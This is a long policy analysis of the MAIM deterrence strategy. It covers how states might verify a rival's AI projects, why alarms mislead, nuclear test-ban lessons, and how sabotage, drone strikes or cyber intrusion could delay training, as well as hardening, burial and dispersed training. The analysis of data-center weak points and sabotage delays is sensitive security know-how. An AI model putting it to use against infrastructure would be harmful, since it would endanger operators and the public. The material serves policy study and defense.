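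Researchers have measured the reliability of power readings but not of these methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how well they keep it. Staffing may also become less informative when it matters most, because a company could begin a recursion without hiring anybody.

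### Arnold's critique

In the August 2025 essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold argued that these difficulties threaten the whole deterrence scheme. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold thinks MAIM relies too heavily on chips, compute and data centers as measures of progress. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much, and satellites cannot photograph them.

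Such reliance could cause both false alarms and misses. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and American officials mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. In his example of a miss, American agencies fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory has adopted a powerful new model design.

Arnold's main case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required, and credited improved algorithms for part of the saving. The release shocked financial markets. He quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. It inferred that American intelligence agencies had not done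 enough work to warn of DeepSeek's achievement.

Officials' surprise is only indirect evidence of an intelligence failure, because agencies may have had information that officials never read or did not take seriously. The episode is also a weak precedent for a secret leap to superintelligence, because R1's developer, which had fewer chips than the leaders, came close to them without overtaking them, and the leaders can adopt the same algorithms. The case does show that counting chips is a poor way to estimate how good a rival's models are.

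The DeepSeek case was also easy in one respect, because the company published its model and anyone could test it. Leading laboratories hold stronger models than the ones they release, so an analyst who tests every public model will still underestimate what the laboratories can do. A government that wanted to keep a breakthrough secret could keep the model from being released at all.

Arnold also objects that states have too many places to watch. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, each with some of its work spread over several sites, and more in allied countries. He thinks China has an easier time watching its rival because security at American companies is poor. American agencies face companies with close ties to the Chinese government, and a state that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions. Chinese developers partly offset this difficulty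 by publishing many of their models. The imbalance is a problem for mutual observation because the government with less information has more reason to assume the worst.

Spying can make matters worse, because an agent who can report how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal the methods that would help another state get there. A company that discovers an intruder cannot reliably tell whether the intruder came to observe or to steal. Arnold notes that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly allowed each other some espionage, but he doubts that rivals would do so when the information could decide the race. He also expects states to spread false information that makes their projects look less advanced, and doubts that intelligence gathering could keep pace with a sudden breakthrough.

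Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they consider it one of the dangers of any race to superintelligence. Even so, a government that has prepared sabotage and promised to use it will act on its estimates of what a data center is being used for, so mistakes in those estimates do more damage.

### How much an alarm is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how easily false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose 5% of a rival's large AI projects are dangerous, and an intelligence agency correctly flags 80% of those but also mistakenly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

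Out of 1,000 projects, 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless. The agency raises an alarm for 40 of the dangerous ones and 95 of the harmless ones, or 135 in all. The chance that an alarm is correct is therefore:

40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

About seven in ten alarms are false, even though the methods sound fairly accurate. The agency also misses ten dangerous projects. The table shows the effect of changing one of the invented numbers at a time.

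| Assumption | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 30% |
| The agency detects every dangerous project | 34% |
| False alarms fall from 10% to 1% | 81% |
| Only 1% of projects are dangerous | 7% |
| 20% of projects are dangerous | 67% |

Alarms become much more reliable when there are fewer false ones, but hardly more reliable when every dangerous project is caught. This limits methods that recognize training, because harmless projects can involve training too. Suppose a meter detects training without error, and that all dangerous projects and a quarter of harmless ones involve training. If 5% of projects are dangerous, only 17% of the meter's alarms are correct.

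Agencies can judge more reliably by combining evidence. If two independent methods, each as good as the original one, both raise an alarm for the same project, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 77%. But real evidence is rarely independent. A harmless cloud service would need many chips and a lot of power, so it would set off both alarms. The starting figure of 5% is also a guess, and two analysts who disagree about a rival's intentions could draw very different conclusions from the same alarm. Nor does the calculation establish how sure a government should be before it attacks.

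### Inspections, overflights and AI inspectors

Inspecting data centers from the inside is the obvious way to reduce false alarms. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare call for on-site inspectors. Six include challenge inspections, which let one party demand access to a site it suspects. In the strictest version, inspectors have continuous access to every AI chip, cameras watch the hardware, sensors record power and network traffic, and the inspectors rerun samples of the declared work to check that the results match. If doubt remains, the operator has to switch the chips off.

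Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for chips that inspectors know about. Their analysis covers technical feasibility but not commercial secrecy or national sovereignty, the most likely reasons for a government to refuse.

Overflights would be less intrusive. Five of the eight proposals include surveillance from aircraft, for which the Treaty on Open Skies offers a model. From 2002, the treaty let member states fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory at short notice. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, and China never joined. An aircraft can fly below clouds and carry sharper heat sensors than most satellites, so it could help confirm that a site exists and is running, but it could not identify the work being done there.

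Hendrycks and colleagues list a more ambitious measure, AI-assisted inspections of data centers. An AI system could read a site's code and records on the premises and report only whether the operator had followed the rules, so the inspecting state would not see the model's weights or the company's research.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a draft that its author published to attract criticism, describes a system that could support such a verdict. Devices called network taps copy the data that passes between servers. The operator keeps the copies but gives inspectors cryptographic commitments, which work like fingerprints and would expose any later alteration. Inspectors can then choose records at random, and the operator has to feed them into a secure computer that both sides have checked. According to the draft, this computer reveals only a disclosure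 in a format agreed beforehand.

Such a system could confirm that a particular program ran on particular data, but deciding whether the program is dangerous is much harder. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms inspectors have usually had a physical property to measure. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz write that AI has no comparable test for harmful outcomes, and that methods for interpreting models are not yet good enough to provide one that experts would accept. Two rival governments would also have to trust the AI inspector, and each would suspect the other of having tampered with it.

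One way around this is to verify narrower claims. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples. An operator might prove that its chips are doing only inference, that training follows agreed code and data, or that the model it uses for internal AI research has passed certain safety tests. The last comes closest to addressing a recursion, because it concerns the model doing the research and does not require anyone to judge the research itself.

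### How far the research has got

In July 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* described six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. The working paper concluded that states could eventually become confident in the system, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against determined cheating. The same month, *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, also described workable approaches and argued that early investment would reduce their cost and the security concerns they raise.

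By late 2026, the work had progressed from designs to small experiments. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that applies network taps and recomputation to a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes its results, including the failures.

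A rack holds a tiny fraction of the chips in a leading data center, and a research partner is easier to inspect than a hostile state. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), a December survey whose writer disclaims expertise, says the technical tools "aren't ready to deploy today". The writer thinks a treaty to pause training now would probably require countries to shut down data centers and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let some of those data centers restart.

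### Lessons from the nuclear test ban

Better tools might not be enough to produce an agreement. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

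In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, draws three warnings for AI from this episode. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it.

One warning is that inspections can reveal secrets along with evidence of compliance. An inspector who checks whether a training run stayed below the limit may also learn how fast a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory works. Missile silos were easier to verify without exposing secrets because states could observe them from a distance and they had no civilian use. Verification in biology is closer to the AI case, since the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

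Better monitoring can also make spying easier. Software that detects a hidden training run could also be used to infer a laboratory's schedule of experiments from a series of routine reports. A state that hands over data has to consider what a rival will be able to infer from it years later, with much better AI.

The last warning is that no measurement can determine how much verification is adequate. During the nuclear test-ban debates, scientists knew that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban treated this possibility as decisive, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and how much a cheater would risk. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to use hypothetical cheating methods the same way. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) similarly concludes from nuclear verification that good verification means avoiding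 worst-case thinking.

Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears espionage restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Politicians in the rival state then demand a stricter standard, which requires more intrusive monitoring and increases the first state's fear of espionage. A technically better monitor could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

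To slow this cycle, he proposes a requirement he calls filterability. Monitoring systems should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He admits that nobody has shown this is possible against a hostile state. He also wants scientists from both sides to test the methods together before negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientific experts did this for monitoring nuclear tests, and the later test-ban treaty adopted many of its ideas, but its work took two decades.

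Daley considers large training runs worth monitoring for now, because they need so many chips and so much power that evidence appears before the model is finished. He does not expect this to last, since models can also gain abilities by using more compute during inference. His analysis assumes that both states want early warning of each other's progress, but a state that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring.

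### The circularity objection

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections from a reluctant leader, so that they need not depend on espionage alone. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025). A state must be able to recognize a dangerous project before it can threaten one, so if it needs inspections to do that, it cannot use the threat to obtain them.

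According to Abecassis, one way around this problem is to threaten things a state can already identify, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. He compares this to blackmail and expects states to resist it. He would prefer to move the threshold to something easier to observe, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. That would make monitoring practical but would hold back useful AI.

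Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with what each state can do alone and develop into international verification later. Security at most AI companies is lax enough that capable states can already see much of what happens inside them, and governments will not hurry to build verification systems unless they are forced to. On this account, espionage supports a rough form of deterrence, the danger of mistakes gives both sides a reason to want inspections, and inspections then make the threats more precise.

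This removes the circularity, but it makes the first stage depend on how good each country's espionage is. If Arnold is right about the difference in access, China could begin with fairly good knowledge of American projects, while the United States would be guessing about Chinese ones. Companies are also likely to tighten security as the stakes rise, which would make espionage less useful before inspections had replaced it.

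A state could also treat the refusal of an inspection as the offense. Unlike a secret research program, a refusal is easy to observe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nuclear nonproliferation works partly this way, since other states may presume that a country blocking inspectors is breaking the rules. But those countries had agreed to inspections beforehand. Without such an agreement, a refusal would be weak evidence that a government was hiding a bid for superintelligence, because governments have many innocent reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of their most valuable laboratories.

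## What sabotage could do to an AI project

A government trying to disrupt a rival's AI project can best measure its success by the delay it causes, meaning how long the rival takes to get back to where it would otherwise have been. Espionage, the lowest rung of the escalation ladder, causes no delay by itself. The higher rungs might set a project back by anything from a few hours to more than a year.

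### Corrupting a training run

During training, developers regularly save a complete copy of the model, called a checkpoint, because hardware often fails. While training Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, almost eight a day, and still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. A saboteur who only crashes a run therefore adds to a problem that developers already know how to handle.

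If staff notice the damage, the project loses the work done since the last good checkpoint, plus the time it takes to find and fix the fault. With a checkpoint every four hours and immediate detection, the project would lose two hours of work on average. Abecassis of MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference long before the run ended. Even if they were slow to notice, they could go back to the best copy saved before the sabotage.

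The longer sabotage goes unnoticed, the more training the developer loses. If the damage is found after three weeks, the developer loses three weeks of training, provided it has kept a copy of the model from before the damage. If nobody notices until the run is over, the whole run may be wasted. If nobody ever notices, the developer has a worse model than it paid for and may spend months looking for a flaw in its own design.

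Staff who discover an intruder must also work out which model copies, code and data are still sound. If they can't, they must either retrain the model or use one they don't trust. That doubt could delay the project more than the damage itself, particularly if the developer meant the model to design its successors.

A saboteur could also attack repeatedly. If each attack destroys *d* days of work and the attacks come every *n* days, the run takes *n*/(*n* − *d*) times as long. A 100-day run takes 111 days if it loses one day in every ten, and 200 days if it loses five. If *d* is as large as *n*, the run never finishes. But when staff catch each attack within hours, the saboteur has to strike several times a day to do serious harm, and every attack gives staff another chance to find out how the saboteur got in.

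### The Stuxnet precedent

Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the best-documented case of covert sabotage against a strategic technology. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant run at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings.

Abecassis writes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. This fits analysts' usual public estimate, based on international inspectors' counts, that Iran replaced about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009.

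Estimates of the resulting delay vary much more. Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years, while skeptics pointed out that Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can observe how fast the program would have advanced without the attack. The administration also had an interest in the operation looking successful.

Natanz is an imperfect comparison for an AI project. Chips in a training run work in step, so a fault in a few of them can stall all the others until staff remove the bad ones. A small amount of damage could therefore stop more of the work than it did at Natanz, though probably not for long. Most data centers are also connected to the internet, unlike Natanz.

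Other differences favor the defender. Abecassis notes that a project's hardware may come from different manufacturers and belong to different operators, so one piece of malicious software is unlikely to work on all of it. Staff could also turn off the power once they saw machines failing. He expects such an attack to slow a project but not stop it.

### How exposed data centers are to intruders

Specialists who have studied AI data-center security agree that a capable state could probably get in. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, draws on input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and concludes that Western AI data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Chinese state hackers have stayed inside important American networks for months or even years without detection, and foreign intruders frequently breach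 even high-security government systems.

Companies have too little reason to invest in protection because they do not pay for the harm a breach does to national security or to their competitors. There is also no security standard specifically for AI data centers. IAPS is especially concerned about tampering with hardware before anyone installs it, since an attacker could hide a backdoor in cables, cooling or power equipment as well as in chips.

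Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government on AI security. In the report, the brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris estimate that one attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months to a year. They spent a year on the research and visited a major company's data center with former special forces personnel.

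The public version omits the details of this attack, so outsiders can't check the figure. The report also describes what would happen if the attack succeeded, but not how likely that is. The Harris brothers say they heard of one failed attempt to sabotage a critical component, which would have closed a facility for months if it had succeeded.

Their explanation for the long repair time is easier to assess. Chinese factories make most or all of the world's supply of many data-center components, and customers already wait years for some of them. An attacker who destroys a component that is slow to replace can therefore cause a long outage with little damage. The brothers expect that if China thinks the United States is close to superintelligence, it will delay replacement parts, which could lengthen American repairs without China attacking anything.

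Security may have improved since then. OpenAI told Perrigo that the criticisms of its practices seemed outdated. The Gladstone report acknowledged some progress at leading laboratories over the previous year, but still considered their protection completely inadequate against states.

These assessments are better evidence about whether intruders can gain access to an AI project than about how long sabotage could delay it. An intruder who can copy files may be unable to damage cooling equipment, and a spy agency with good access has a reason not to sabotage anything, because sabotage could expose its source.

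### The 2026 strikes on Gulf data centers

Physical attacks on data centers have a recent precedent. At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded with missiles and drones against American bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East. Early on March 1, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone damaged an AWS facility in Bahrain when it landed nearby.

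*Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes AWS's account of structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from fighting the fires. AWS had guards, fences and cameras at its sites, but these protect against intruders and are useless against drones.

AWS divides its data centers into regions, each with at least three separate zones, so that if one zone fails, the others can take over. In the UAE, the drone strikes severely affected two of the three zones at once. AWS's early count was 25 interrupted services and 34 others with problems, according to heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones*. Customers of banks, payment companies, ride-hailing apps and food-delivery services noticed the disruption.

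Accounts differ on how far the disruption spread. Chan reported on March 3 that the effects seemed localized and limited, unlike earlier AWS software failures, which had caused outages worldwide. Six weeks later, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) described widespread regional and global disruption. Iran had struck again by then. According to Tom's Hardware, drones hit the Bahrain operation a second time later in March, and the last reported strike, in early April, put several zones completely out of service.

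On March 31, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps also threatened eighteen other companies, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Oracle and the Emirati AI company G42. IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) reports that the Guards promised to attack one company facility for every assassination in Iran, starting the next evening. The list omitted Amazon, whose data centers Iran had already hit. The threat seems to have covered the companies' sites in the Middle East and not those in the United States, as Quartz noted.

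Two days later, the Guards announced that they had hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, which the city's government denied, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*. The authorities did confirm that debris from an intercepted attack had fallen on the front of an Oracle building, and said that nobody was hurt, The Jerusalem Post reported. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, say that an Oracle data center was damaged and that the threat came afterward, but the Guards had already named Oracle in their March 31 statement. No public evidence shows that any computers stopped working.

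AWS's expectations for repairs worsened over the following months. On March 3 it reported progress at the UAE sites. By April 30 it expected recovery to take several months, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* reported that 37 services there were still disrupted. On September 15 the company announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE.

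Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline and that AWS could not recover data stored only in one of the three UAE zones. Six and a half months into the outage, AWS was replacing the equipment but gave no date for reopening. Most customers had moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

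The strikes therefore show that drones can put commercial data centers out of action for more than half a year, even when the buildings are left standing. They are weaker evidence of what sabotage could do to a leading AI project. The damaged sites were not known to be training frontier models, and Tom's Hardware noted in early April that outsiders could not tell whether Iran had hit any AI data centers. Iran was also attacking nearby countries during a war, so it did not have to reach the United States, where the largest American AI sites are.

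The repair time may not apply to a superintelligence project either. AWS had other regions to offer its customers and little reason to hurry new equipment into a war zone. A government racing for superintelligence would try much harder to rebuild quickly. In 2024, xAI got its first Colossus cluster running in 122 days, using an existing factory building.

Other differences could make an AI project slower to recover. A bank's software needs relatively few servers, so the bank can move it to another region. A developer that loses several hundred thousand AI chips is unlikely to find as many idle elsewhere, and the chips are expensive to replace. Tom's Hardware estimates that a data center with 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips contains $4.2 billion of computing hardware and costs at least $6.2 billion in total. For a Chinese developer, American export rules could make replacements even harder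 to get.

### Calculating the delay

A training run needs a fixed amount of computation, so its length depends on how much the project can do each day. If sabotage removes a fraction *f* of the compute and nobody replaces it, a run that would have taken *T* days takes:

*T* ÷ (1 − *f*)

If sabotage removes 30% of a project's computing capacity at the start of a 100-day training run, the run takes about 143 days (100 ÷ 0.7). If the loss comes on day 60, it slows only the last 40 days of work, and the run takes about 117 days.

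The formula treats the project's total compute as constant, but leading projects keep adding chips. Epoch AI found that compute at the largest single site doubles every seven months. If a project's total compute grows at that pace, losing half of it returns the project to the amount it had seven months earlier. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for other losses.

| Share of compute lost | Length of a 100-day run | Growth lost |
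|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 days | 1 month |
| 30% | 143 days | 4 months |
| 50% | 200 days | 7 months |
| 90% | 1,000 days | 23 months |

The delay rises steeply only when the attacker destroys most of the compute. An attack that disabled 11% of a project's chips, the share of centrifuges that Stuxnet affected, would add 12 days to a 100-day run.

Repairs reduce the delay. If a project loses a fraction *f* of its compute and restores it after *R* days, while the run is still going, the delay is *f* × *R*. Losing 30% for 60 days delays the run by 18 days, and a developer that loses its only large site for six months is delayed by six months. Doubling the repair time adds as much delay as doubling the damage, which is why scarce components matter so much.

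A company may also be able to move chips from other work to training. Suppose it uses half its chips for training and half to serve customers. If it lost 30% of the total, it could continue training at full speed by reducing service to customers, as long as the remaining chips were suitable and close enough together. To slow its training, an attacker would have to destroy more than half of its chips or make it unwilling to abandon its customers.

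The Gladstone claim concerns a $2 billion site, which at Tom's Hardware's prices would have at most about 16,000 Blackwell chips, less than 3% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Losing a site of that size for a year would barely delay a leading developer. The same $20,000 attack might work on a much larger site, but readers can't tell from the public version of the report.

Amazon also lost only a small share of its total capacity in the Gulf strikes. AWS has 39 regions, and by September it had lost the equivalent of one and a third. If the regions were all the same size, that would be about 3% of its capacity. A 100-day job spread evenly across all of them would take three or four days longer.

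### How many targets an attacker would have to hit

Hendrycks and colleagues write of the "relative ease" of sabotaging a dangerous AI project. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, disagree. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats this objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

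Much of this disagreement is about the attacker's goal. Stopping all AI development in a large country could well require hundreds of strikes, since the 99 sites in Epoch AI's inventory hold only about half of the world's AI compute. But MAIM is a threat against individual projects, and a company's largest training run may depend on one or two sites.

Such a project might respond by borrowing other companies' chips, especially with its government's help. Suppose the United States pooled the five largest American sites listed earlier, which together have the capacity of about 4.9 million H100s. Colossus 2 accounts for 30% of that, so losing it would stretch a 100-day run to 143 days. If the attacker disabled the three largest, the run would take about 315 days. Three successful attacks would seriously delay the project but not stop it, and the government could still bring in smaller sites.

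The pooled run is an optimistic case for the defender, because the five sites belong to different companies, use different chips and lack fast links to one another. The calculation also assumes that each attack succeeds completely, which favors the attacker.

Future construction could make attacks easier. Vogt and Kollars list planned campuses of 7 to 11 gigawatts in Texas, Utah and Montana, each several times the size of any site operating now. They think a large part of a country's economic activity could come to depend on a few dozen such sites. But they point out that most American and Chinese data centers are inside their owners' borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Iran's drones, for example, could reach the Gulf but could not cross the Pacific.

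Cyberattacks avoid the problem of distance, but an attacker needs a separate way into each differently built site. An attack on many sites must also hit them at roughly the same time, because the first outage would alert operators at the others. The "relative ease" claim is much more convincing for disrupting a single site once than for preventing a determined government from finishing its project.

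Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined crisis, suggest the same thing. Abecassis describes two, called *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. In both, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, but both sides kept advancing, only more slowly. He had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

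He acknowledges that the sample is limited. The results also depend on the organizers' assumptions about how well sabotage works, so they can't independently confirm that it only slows a project. They are more informative about the players, who were willing to use sabotage and did not stop when the other side used it on them.

If both sides slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Suppose one country needs 100 days to finish a decisive project and its rival needs 190. If each loses 30% of its compute, they finish on day 143 and day 271, so the gap grows from 90 days to 129. Even if the leader lost half its compute and the rival only a tenth, the leader would still finish first, on day 200, and the rival would finish on day 211.

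## Hardening, burying and dispersing data centers

A developer can make its data centers less vulnerable by burying its chips, defending its buildings against drones and hackers, keeping spare capacity, or spreading its work over several places. Each measure costs money or slows the work, and most protect against only some rungs of the escalation ladder.

### Building underground

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, so a government set on building superintelligence might put its chips deep underground. They estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, adding several years, and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Their chapter cites no source for either figure.

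Larry Hall, whose Kansas company Survival Condo sells bunkers, gives much lower estimates in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026). He expects a new underground, nuclear-hardened data center in the United States to cost more than $2,000 per square foot, twice the price of building above ground, and to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years on the surface. On those numbers, burial might roughly double the construction time but would not triple it. However, Hall has an interest in making bunkers sound affordable, and most of his clients want sites smaller than an average data center. Nobody has built a gigawatt site underground, so his experience is weak evidence of what one would require.

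The cost estimate is easier to check because most of the money goes on chips. Tom's Hardware's prices imply a cost of about $73 billion for a site as large as Colossus 2, roughly two-thirds of it for computing hardware. If burial doubled all other costs, the total would be about $97 billion. A buried site three times as large would cost nearly $300 billion. "Several hundred billion" is therefore plausible for a future site, but the same site would cost well over $200 billion above ground, so a government that could afford the chips could probably afford to bury them too.

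Delay is the more serious obstacle. At recent growth rates, the computing capacity of the largest site rises roughly elevenfold in two years. A developer that needed two extra years to dig would have to plan for roughly eleven times the capacity from the start. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that enlarging an underground facility tenfold after construction would be prohibitively difficult.

Burial also leaves essential equipment exposed. Removing 1 gigawatt of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 24 cubic meters of water a second, the flow of a small river. That heat has to reach cooling towers, a river or the sea, and the electricity has to come in from outside. An attacker who can't reach the chips can hit the cooling and power equipment instead. The owner would keep its most expensive hardware but could lose months of work if replacement parts were slow to arrive.

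Small data centers are much easier to put underground. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have put them in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. The cheapest facility that Hall's company has priced was an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker, at $45 million, less per square foot than he quotes for a new building on the surface. It might hold 25,000 H100s, under 2% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Cawley (2026), in *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed*, reports that Russia may also move sites underground to protect them from Ukrainian drones.

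### Defending sites on the surface

Walls and blast-proof panels cost far less than a bunker. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues) cites an estimate that such features add 5 to 7% to the cost of a data center. The estimate comes from Integrated Security Systems, a company that sells them. These features help against car bombs, break-ins and flying debris, but a heavy missile would still destroy the building.

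After Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites, Emirati officials began adding drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming to plans for a huge AI campus, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). They were also likely to add blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling.

An attacker can choose how many drones to send. If a defense has an independent 90% chance of stopping each drone, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If the defense stops each drone with 99% probability, that chance is still 18%. One drone may do little damage, but a campaign can go on for weeks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) concludes that neither hardening nor air defense may be reliable against sustained swarms of cheap drones, or against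 attacks on the power supply.

Concrete and interceptors do not protect data centers from hackers or insiders. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank American Security Project, found that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center, and that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on one. Some weak points, such as utilities, are outside the data center operator's control. A Chinese hacking group called Volt Typhoon spent ten months inside the network of a small Massachusetts utility that supplies both electricity and drinking water.

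The think tank estimates that cyber and physical defenses will need an additional $2 billion by 2030, a tiny fraction of what the sites cost. The effect on research is probably a bigger drawback than the expense, because a laboratory that vets its staff, restricts who can see its code and cuts its training systems off from the internet will work more slowly than a competitor that does none of this.

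Better security also creates a conflict within the MAIM strategy, which calls for protecting model weights from rogue actors while leaving AI projects open to sabotage by great powers. A company could perhaps aim for security that stops a criminal gang but not a major intelligence service. However, no company would settle for that if it could do better, and its government would be unlikely to encourage it to.

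### Keeping spare capacity

A developer can cheaply store copies of a model in several places. The complete training state of a trillion-parameter model might fill ten to twenty terabytes. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that keeping copies in different regions is the cheapest way to protect data. A developer with good backups can lose a building without losing its model, but it still needs somewhere to continue training.

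Full protection against an outage requires duplicating everything, including the power, cooling and AI hardware. The copy can be in the same region or hundreds of miles away, where a regional disaster would not affect it. A bank might accept that expense, but an AI developer in a race would be leaving half of its chips idle. Holding even 20% in reserve would extend a 100-day training run to 125 days. In practice, the chips that serve customers are a better reserve, since they earn money until an emergency.

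Power shortages make idle capacity even harder to justify. The American Security Project reports that an estimated 60% of the American data-center capacity planned for 2027 was stalled as of May 2026.

### Training across several sites

Dispersal puts the chips at every site to work, but the obstacle is communication between sites. In ordinary training across two sites, each site holds a copy of the model, processes different data, calculates how the weights should change, and exchanges those changes with the other site before taking the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, every exchange sends 16 trillion bits in each direction, which takes 160 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabits (100 billion bits) a second. If the calculation takes five seconds, the chips are idle 97% of the time.

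Developers can reduce the waiting by exchanging less often or by compressing what they send. If the sites exchange *S* bits over a link of capacity *B* after every *H* steps, and each step takes *t* seconds, the share of time that the chips spend calculating is:

*Ht* ÷ (*Ht* + *S/B*)

The table applies this to the same model.

| Sites exchange results after | 100 gigabits/s, 16-bit | 100 gigabits/s, 4-bit | 1,000 gigabits/s, 16-bit |
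|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 3% | 11% | 24% |
| 24 steps | 43% | 75% | 88% |
| 100 steps | 76% | 93% | 97% |

Real systems can do better by sending results while the next calculation runs. Distance matters less, because a signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of fiber in about five milliseconds.

When sites exchange updates infrequently, their copies of the model drift apart as each adapts to its own data. DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets each site take many training steps alone, then averages the changes from all the sites and uses the average to update a shared model. The method's usefulness depends on how much worse that model is than one trained in the ordinary way.

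Dispersing training across data centers seems to reduce the quality of small models very little. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) describes earlier work in which the low-communication training method DiLoCo and its descendants trained models of up to 10 billion parameters with as little as one five-hundredth of the usual amount of communication. With up to eight copies of the model, DiLoCo matched ordinary training on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to the paper, however, researchers have mostly compared perplexity and rarely checked how well the models do at actual tasks after further training.

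Later methods try to shorten the remaining delays. Synchronizing every site with every other can take several minutes in widely spread networks. *NoLoCo* (2025) removes this network-wide exchange and reports perplexity up to 4% better than DiLoCo's. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a system for training models of more than 100 billion parameters over slow links.

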